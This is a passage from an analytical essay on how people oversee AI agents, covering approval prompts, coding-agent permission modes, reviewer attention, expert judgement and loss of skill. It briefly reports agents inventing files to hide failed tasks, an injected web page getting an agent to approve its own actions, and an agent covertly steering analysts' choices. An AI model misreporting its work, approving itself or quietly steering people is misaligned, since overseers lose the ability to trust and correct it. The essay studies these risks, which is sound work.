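Payoffs are a bad way to represent permission, though. At p = 0.97, the calculation favours booking without asking, even if the hospital requires a doctor's consent. Subtracting a penalty for breaking the rule wouldn't guarantee compliance, because a large enough benefit would outweigh any fixed penalty. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) therefore argues that authorisation can't be represented only as a penalty. The agent should first rule out what it has no authority to do, then compare the remaining options.

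### Approving single actions

An approval prompt shows the user one action and lets her allow or refuse it. The designer has to decide which actions need one. In Magentic-UI, developers mark each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always triggers a prompt, and scrolling never does. For a possibly irreversible action, such as clicking a button, a language model determines whether to show a prompt.

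Half of the participants thought the agent needn't ask before putting an item in a shopping cart, while two preferred more prompts than were necessary. Four wanted an option to change the action, in addition to "approve" and "reject". The doctor would often need this option too, for example if the test is right but the date is wrong.

Coding agents let users choose how many permission prompts they see. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

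| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the working folders and take a few other harmless actions | Sensitive work or unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands | Code the user is reviewing |
| Plan | Read files, and run commands that a second model approves where auto mode is available | Exploring code before changing it |
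| Auto | Everything, with safety checks by a second model | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Read files in the working folders and use pre-approved tools, with almost everything else refused | Locked-down scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated machines only |

Manual mode gives the user the most control in principle, but most changes require a click and a moment's thought. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure doesn't show how many bad actions users approve.

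In auto mode, a second model checks actions before they run. It blocks anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. The agent then has to try another approach. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the user gets a prompt only if the agent keeps getting blocked. For most actions, the user therefore moves from approving each one (in the loop) to supervising (on the loop). Auto mode became the default on most paid plans in August 2026, and newer versions of Claude Code start in it by default in the terminal and in a popular code editor.

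Users can also write rules for particular tools. A rule that forbids a tool holds in every mode, even when the user has turned off the other checks. A clinic could use such a rule to prevent its agent from cancelling existing appointments, so no doctor would have to approve or refuse a cancellation. However, someone has to foresee which actions to forbid.

Approval prompts also protect against attacks, as long as the agent can't answer them itself. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks and other risky scenarios on Magentic-UI, and none succeeded with the default protections on. With the protections off, instructions hidden in a web page could get the agent to log into its own interface and approve its own actions.

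### Interrupting

A user has to know what an agent is doing to interrupt it at the right moment. Magentic-UI shows the agent's browser live and animates each click before it happens. The user can pause the agent, take over the browser, correct something and hand control back. Participants did this when the agent was slow or made a mistake, such as looking up Monday prices for a weekend visit. Some also took over to enter passwords themselves.

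Watching an agent takes time, and one participant thought having to watch throughout would defeat the purpose of using one. People who had left a task running sometimes noticed a mistake several steps late and wanted to restart from the step where it happened. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also create extra work. If the doctor stops her agent after 12 of 40 bookings, someone has to find out which patients already have an appointment.

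Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people use these controls in ordinary work by comparing Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it.

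The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened as tasks got harder. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The technology site The Decoder described the change less favourably, stressing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. On that reading, people mostly supervise less as they gain experience, since they give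 up manual approval in an extra fifth of their sessions and add about four interruptions per hundred turns.

The data fit both readings. A log records when someone interrupts, but not whether the user was watching during the other 91% of turns. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may just reflect people adjusting their settings. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025 while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so fewer interventions can also mean there is less to correct. Finding out which users supervise better would require knowing how many of the agent's mistakes each group missed.

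The study covers one company's product, and Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions. Nearly all the sessions involved programming, where a user can often run the code to see if it works. The doctor can't check as quickly whether a patient needed a blood test, so her habits may develop differently.

### Reviewing a finished batch

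A doctor who lets the agent finish can review a list of all 40 bookings at once instead of answering 40 prompts. She can also compare entries and notice if two patients have the same slot. But the list doesn't show whom the agent left out. To check that, she needs to know how it searched the records.

Magentic-UI gives the user a final answer along with the actions and screenshots for each step, and lets them ask follow-up questions. Some study participants checked the code and every screenshot, while others glanced at the result. Many found long histories overwhelming and asked for more visual summaries. Several noticed a problem but accepted the result. One got five recipes instead of six and thought that was good enough, and another saw that the agent had not taken the aquarium's prices from its official site but still trusted the answer.

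That may be sensible for recipes. For blood tests, the doctor could sort the list to put unusual cases first, such as patients whose last result the agent could not find.

### Undoing

An undo button makes mistakes less harmful, so the agent can ask less often. Suppose the doctor can cancel a wrong booking before it affects anyone, which reduces the loss from 40 to 4. Acting is then worth 10p − 4(1 − p), or 14p − 4. This is better than asking when p is above 0.5, compared with 0.95 without undo. This works only if she notices the mistake in time, so undo can replace some prompts but not her review.

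ECHO saves a copy of the presentation before every change. In a test on 11 real files, with edits of up to several hundred operations, undo restored every file byte for byte. This addressed a fear raised in the first interviews, where four of the ten people said they avoided using AI on nearly finished slides because it might break something they had spent hours on.

Coding agents offer similar tools with narrower guarantees. The command-line version of GitHub's Copilot takes a snapshot of the user's workspace at each prompt, which the user can restore. Claude Code can undo the agent's direct edits to files, but Anthropic warns that it doesn't track changes made through shell commands. A user who doesn't know this may believe she has restored everything.

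Restoring a snapshot can't take back a message that a patient has already read. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of almost a million were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. But about half of the sample was software work, and an agent that contacts patients would take irreversible actions far more often. The clinic could have the agent make all the bookings but send the notifications only after the doctor has reviewed the list.

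### What scientists want to keep under their own control

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, interviewed 17 natural, applied and social scientists about the agents they would accept in their own work (*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, November 2026). Many were happy to hand over large data sets, coding, documentation and administration. But they still wanted to be able to check the work and to remain responsible for it. Several compared AI answers with the original publications because they expected subtle errors.

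Ai2 concludes that researchers need to check more than an agent's final answer. They may also need to know which sources it left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. Even a correct result may be unusable if the agent read confidential data without permission. Ai2 also thinks scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on. The interviewees came from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so they may not represent scientists in general. They also described what they wanted rather than how they behave.

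Existing controls cover some of these wishes. Permission rules can keep an agent out of confidential files, and a saved record of its actions can show which method it used. Magentic-UI can also assign a step to the user, so a scientist could let the agent collect the data, then interpret it herself. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible for it had learned nothing in the process.

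## Whether people catch errors when they review

A stop button or an approval prompt is useful only if the person in charge of it notices when something is wrong. The case for human review assumes that the reviewer looks at the output, can recognise an error in it, decides independently of the machine, and improves the result. Sometimes all of these assumptions hold, as in 1983, when a Soviet officer on duty correctly judged that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

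To stop an error, a reviewer has to look, recognise it and trust her own judgement in the same case, so small weaknesses multiply. Suppose a doctor reads 80% of the wrong drafts properly, recognises the error in 80% of those, and then follows her own judgement instead of the software's 80% of the time. The share of errors she stops is

q = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The reviewer misses almost half of the errors, even though she isn't bad at any part of the job. Whether her review improves the result also depends on how many good drafts she makes worse and how long she takes.

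### Looking

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it tested how closely people look at approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

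The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers stopped only six commands that the check would have allowed.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
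| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the two safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, little more than half a percentage point above the software alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only six, or 5%, of those it missed. Six catches are too few to be sure of the second rate, but the difference suggests that people and software tend to miss the same things, which makes a second check less valuable.

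Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check performed equally well throughout. Each session contained only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Approval fatigue is still a plausible explanation, because someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

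Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement of the new default. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose customer database is at risk may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could also have made them more careful than usual. Catch rates alone favour strict checks, because software that refused every command would have scored 100%. A full comparison would also count the harmless commands that each side refused.

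In everyday use, Claude Code's users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan usually comes before the work starts and describes something the user cares about, whereas a permission prompt may come after dozens of others that day and concern a command the user barely understands. The difference isn't a clean measure of attention, though, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, and someone who rejects one may simply prefer another approach.

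Many users have also set Claude Code to show fewer permission prompts, so they often have nothing to review. In June 2026, almost half of its command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each session. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing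 riskier work. The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they would differ between equally dangerous modes if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one than in the other.

The findings are a good argument against relying on people to approve hundreds of routine commands, but not against all human review of an agent's work. Anthropic still recommends that users review an agent's actions themselves before it makes high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

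Reviewers may also lack the time to look. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that agents' interactive working hours at the company outnumbered employees' six to one by August 2026. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the estimates by department:

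| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so the last row corresponds to more than six million words. An engineer who spent a whole 40-hour week reading would get through about 9% of the text, and checking it would take longer than reading it.

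If people can read only a fraction of the agents' output, someone has to choose which parts to read, and the agents give little help with that choice. Hochstein quotes an engineer at Anthropic who compared the agents to children who sound equally urgent whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding. Anthropic uses its own agents far more heavily than most companies do. People also don't need to read everything, because much of the output is intermediate work and automated tests can find many mistakes in code.

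Reviewers are also under pressure to answer quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at the company. A manager who wants more output from the agents will see that delay as waste, although people may spend some of it thinking.

A doctor checking a drafted reply is in a better position because she can read 150 words in 36 seconds. The more important question is whether she will recognise a mistake.

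### Recognising an error

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care doctors worked through a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Depending on the draft, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty reply unedited.

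A doctor who sends a reply unedited may have skimmed it, or may have read it carefully and believed it. But at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, so some of them must have edited the message and still left the error in. Those doctors had evidently read at least part of the draft.

A dangerous command and a wrong reply to a patient are hard to catch for different reasons. Anyone with the right training can see from the text of a command that it will delete a database. But a drafted reply such as "keep taking your current dose" looks fine unless the doctor knows that a colleague changed the dose last week. She may have to open the chart to find out, and she is unlikely to do that if nothing in the draft makes her suspicious.

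The simulation included only twenty doctors, and no real patient depended on their answers. In a clinic, a doctor might notice a mistake because they remember the patient. But more than a fifth of the simulated drafts contained an error. If errors are rarer in practice, doctors may catch a smaller share of them, since psychologists have found that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. The simulation also didn't measure how many mistakes the same doctors would have made without drafts, and missed errors count against drafts only if doctors make fewer or less serious errors on their own.

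Even the best doctors may not be safe from this problem. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an older study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that helps detect cancer. With the software, the six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers than they did without it. They may have taken an unmarked area as a sign that nothing was there. Only six readers were in this group, and today's software is better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a hospital can solve the problem by giving the review to its most experienced staff.

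### Deciding independently

Sometimes a draft or an analysis contains no error, but a different choice would have been just as reasonable. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tested the common assumption that in such cases the agent does the calculations and gives advice, while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 analysts use Claude Code to evaluate an advisory service run by a fictional farming cooperative. All of them had experience with causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what. The cooperative's board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise to end it. Before they could make a recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists along with the recommendation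 itself:

| Choice | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | Compare changes over time between farms with and without the service | Compare the two groups' results, adjusting for other differences |
| Farms to assess | Only those that enrolled | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Equal | In proportion to production |

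An expert could defend either option in each row. According to a Chinese account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each choice could shift the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for every choice, and the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option. The analysts did not know about the coin flips. A German report, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), adds that the agent had to stay honest, could not falsify data, and was supposed to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

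Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. Switching the agent from one option to the other raised the share of analysts who chose the second option from 14% to 86% on average.

Part of this influence came from the agent stating its preference before the analyst had taken a position, which happened in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number or proposal one hears, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The agent also influenced analysts who had already taken a position. They switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

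The analysts' own accounts showed little of this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, though they remembered most of their decisions correctly.

Analysts who didn't mention the agent may still have been aware of its influence. People justifying a choice usually give their reasons, not the conversation in which they heard them. A doctor who explains a treatment by citing a guideline rarely adds that a colleague pointed it out. An analyst may also have found the agent's argument convincing and adopted it deliberately. Whether or not the analysts were aware of the agent's influence, asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence, as Turner concludes.

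The same happens without AI. In another experiment described by The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices influenced their judgement as much as the students'. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their own expertise.

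Experience, education, self-rated expertise and level of trust in AI didn't reliably protect the analysts either, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report. With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate protective effect. Nearly a third of the participants had worked in analysis for two years or less.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference on that question shifted the analysts' answers by 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Yet the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. It suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion through the steps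 that lead to it, even when a person makes the final decision.

Eleven other analysts did the task without the agent. Six of them (55%) produced analyses with serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of the analyses done with the agent. The group also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. But it was small, and according to 新智元 its members had chosen not to use AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. Even so, the analysts who let the agent settle most of their choices probably didn't do worse work as a result, and may well have done better.

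Since neither option was wrong, following the agent was not overreliance. The problem is that the analyst's signature can mislead other people. A board that hires an expert assumes it is getting the expert's judgement. If it hires a second expert as a check, it assumes the two are independent, but they may not be if both use the same model. When the agent had no instructions about which side to take, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten consultants could therefore agree because they had all used the same software.

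KIberblick points out that reviewing only for errors won't reveal this kind of influence. Doctors make many similar choices when they answer patients' messages. For a mild cough, it may be equally reasonable to tell the patient to wait a week or to offer an appointment. If the drafts always offer an appointment, a clinic's practice could change even though no doctor sent a wrong message or decided to change it.

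How strong the effect is in ordinary work remains uncertain. The researchers had told the agent to argue for one side, and an agent without that instruction might present its choice less forcefully. The study used only one task, with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started, which protects less against adjusting the plan to fit the results than registering it beforehand.

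### Improving the result

A reviewer who catches some errors can still make the overall result worse by overruling the machine when it is right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) measures the net effect by combining 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but slightly worse, by about 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever was better by itself, the person or the AI.

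The average combines two different results. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI alone when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. This is probably because the person has to decide when to follow the AI and when to overrule it, and someone who is good at the task is usually better at deciding this.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI did worse when people had to choose between options, as in diagnosing a disease, and significantly better when they created something, such as a text. The results for creative tasks are less certain because only about a tenth of the data came from them. The doctor is creating something when she rewrites a stiff paragraph and making a decision when she judges whether a dose is right, so the drafts might help her with the writing, but her review might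 add little to the decision about the dose.

These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most of them involved systems that are weak by current standards. A trial with a language model, published in the same month as the meta-analysis, found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those with ordinary reference tools. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with ordinary tools.

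Results from breast screening are more encouraging. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read the high-risk images, and one read most of the others. According to results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, this approach found 81% of cancers, compared with 74% when two radiologists read every image without the software. It caused no more false alarms, and the radiologists had far fewer images to read. The trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed to the result.

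AI now outperforms many doctors at diagnosis. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

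The study didn't test physicians as reviewers, but one can estimate what they could add. Suppose they were as likely to be right on the cases the system got wrong as on those it got right. Out of 100 hard cases, they would be right in about 6 of the 17 that the system got wrong, and wrong in about 53 of the 83 that it got right. A physician who could always tell these situations apart would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%. One who replaced the system's answer with her own whenever they disagreed would lower it to 36%. A reviewer could therefore contribute, but she would need a way to tell her correct disagreements from her mistaken ones, which would be almost nine times as common.

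Simulated cases leave out part of what doctors know. A case file contains what someone thought worth recording, whereas a doctor in a clinic may see that a patient is too frightened to mention a symptom. Generalists would also normally refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist. A reviewer who has relevant information that the system lacks can improve on its diagnosis, even if the system generally diagnoses more accurately than she does. If she has only the same file, a hospital should be able to show that her review helps before relying on it.

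### What it is worth to ask an imperfect reviewer

These findings change when an agent should ask before it acts. In the example of the doctor's bookings, a wanted booking was worth 10, an unwanted one −40, a missed one −5 and a question −2. The chance that she wanted the booking was p.

Now suppose that she approves every booking she wants but catches only a share q of those she doesn't want. The average value of asking is

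10p − 40(1 − p)(1 − q) − 2

Acting without asking is worth 10p − 40(1 − p). Subtracting this from the value of asking leaves

40q(1 − p) − 2

The first term is the average harm that asking prevents, and asking is better than acting only if this term exceeds 2. Asking also has to be better than doing nothing, which is worth −5p.

Asking is most useful when acting and doing nothing are equally good, which in this example happens when p is about 0.73. Asking then prevents about 10.9q of harm, where q is the share of unwanted bookings the doctor catches. That exceeds 2 only if q is above about 0.18. If q is lower, asking is never the best choice, whatever the value of p.

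The table uses catch rates from the experiments on looking and recognising. The experiments used different tasks, so the rates only illustrate how much the answer depends on the reviewer.

| Share caught (q) | Where the figure comes from | Value of asking at p = 0.8 | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A perfect reviewer | 6 | 0.13 and 0.95 |
| 0.33 | Roughly the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation | 0.7 | 0.69 and 0.85 |
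| 0.17 | Anthropic's testers early in a session | −0.6 | Never |
| 0.136 | All of Anthropic's testers | −0.9 | Never |
| 0.05 | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | −1.6 | Never |

At p = 0.8, acting without asking is worth 0. Prompting an inattentive reviewer is therefore worse than not prompting her, because the harm it prevents doesn't make up for the time it takes her. The agent should still leave the booking alone when p is below 0.73.

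Greater danger does little to justify a prompt when the reviewer is poor. If the harm from an unwanted action rises from 40 to 400, the minimum q at which a prompt is worthwhile falls only from 0.18 to about 0.14, because the greater danger makes the prompt more valuable but also strengthens the case for not acting at all. A clinic with inattentive reviewers would usually do better to forbid its agent from taking a very harmful action than to add a prompt for it.

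The cost of the question matters much more, because the minimum for q rises in proportion to it. If the agent interrupts the doctor while she is examining a patient, raising the cost from 2 to 6, she has to catch at least 55% of unwanted bookings for the question to be worthwhile. If the cost is only 0.5, perhaps because the question comes at a quiet moment and she can answer it at a glance, 5% is enough.

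An automated check could replace some of these questions, but it doesn't have all the information the doctor has. Software may detect a command that deletes a database, but it can't detect that a blood test is unwanted if the doctor and her patient agreed in person to postpone it and nobody wrote that down. The agent has to ask her about such bookings or not make them.

The calculation also treats q as fixed, but Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. If the doctor tires in the same way, each question makes her answers to later ones less reliable. After an agent has asked her about 40 routine bookings, she may approve a forty-first that she would have stopped if she had been paying attention.

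## Ways to keep reviewers attentive and skilled

By the early 1980s, computers ran many chemical plants and power stations, and the operators' job was to watch and take over when something went wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that the better such a system works, the less practice its operator gets. Yet operators have to step in when the process behaves unusually, so they need more skill than average. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most spending on training.

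Bainbridge also doubted that people could reliably monitor an automated system. In experiments on vigilance, even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

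A doctor's inbox is busier than a control room, so lost practice may be a bigger problem for doctors than boredom. After five years of editing drafts, a doctor may have had little recent practice in working out what to ask a patient with a new symptom. She needs that skill when a draft leaves out the important question.

### How careless approvals could make drafts worse

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent look for evidence, weigh alternatives and practise the task less often, so over time they become worse at judging the agent's work.

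Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the agent's work harder to judge. If a tired doctor sends a fluent draft without checking it, the developer counts it as a success and trains the next model on it. The new model writes drafts that doctors are more likely to send unedited, perhaps because they are more accurate, but perhaps only because they sound more confident and are easier to skim. The doctor then has even less reason to look closely. In the simulated inbox described earlier, at least a third of doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so a developer training on their behaviour would have recorded those drafts as good ones.

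This can happen without the developer intending it, as long as approval is a poor measure of quality. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't inspect could also keep its failures there, and researchers have already caught agents inventing files to hide a failed task. But the full loop remains a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence for some of its steps, such as people's preference for models that agree with them, but they don't cite a product that has gone through all of them.

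### Evidence on skill

The best evidence on generative AI and learning comes from a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 mostly junior software developers two programming tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

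The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. They finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Developers without AI made more errors during the task and had to fix them, which may be how they learned.

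How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four developers who let it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. The quiz came straight after the task, and nobody tested what the developers remembered a month later.

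The best-known evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. The study covered only procedures done without the software, 1,443 in all, by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the drop.

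A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

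Both results may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would not help a hospital that plans to keep its software but needs doctors to cope when it fails. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest lasting decline.

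Colonoscopy software marks spots on a video and doesn't generate anything, so these studies provide little evidence of how quickly a doctor might lose the ability to write a good reply. The trial with developers used generative AI, but it measured a new skill over about an hour. None of these studies tested people whose main job was to review. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that current data can't settle how AI affects skills in the population at large, because usage records show what people do with AI, not what they can do without it. Fan proposes linking such records, with consent, to independent tests of skill, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

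### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise while following a multi-step plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. But the Norwegian trial partly supports the objection. Much of the evidence for lasting harm also comes from self-reports and early studies, including one that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

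Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but no interface can make up for a shift that is too long, because a tired reviewer has to read the explanations while tired.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have trained models to do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that such training often relies on people's ratings. If raters prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model will learn to give confident answers. This reply is weaker against training methods that use little human feedback, but with those methods people's approval no longer corrects the model either.

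### Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think for themselves before or while they see the system's answer. One version makes them record their own view first. In a doctor's inbox it could work like this:

1. The doctor opens a message and sees no draft.
2. She chooses what the patient needs, such as reassurance, more questions, an appointment or urgent care.
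3. The draft appears, and the software highlights any conflict with her choice.
4. She decides which to follow, and the software stores both her first choice and her final one.

Choosing from a short list takes a few seconds, while writing a full reply first would defeat the purpose of having a draft. The clinic can also use the stored choices to check whether she tends to be right when she changes her mind.

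Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two others. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to choose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The three forcing designs performed about equally well, so the table combines them.

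| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much better without the AI. Forcing also barely changed the overall score. It raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right on three quarters of the questions. On those questions, the figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% when people saw the suggestion at once to 67% with forcing.

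If both effects stayed the same with a better AI, forcing would raise the number of correct answers only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would be worthwhile only if accepting an error did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. That could easily be true of a drug dose, but probably not of the wording of a greeting.

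Buçinca and colleagues report that users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Users found the forcing designs, which added an extra step, significantly more complex, although the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system could have been due to chance. Forcing also helped people who enjoy mental effort more than it helped those who don't, so the reviewers who need it most may benefit less than others.

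### When forcing doesn't help

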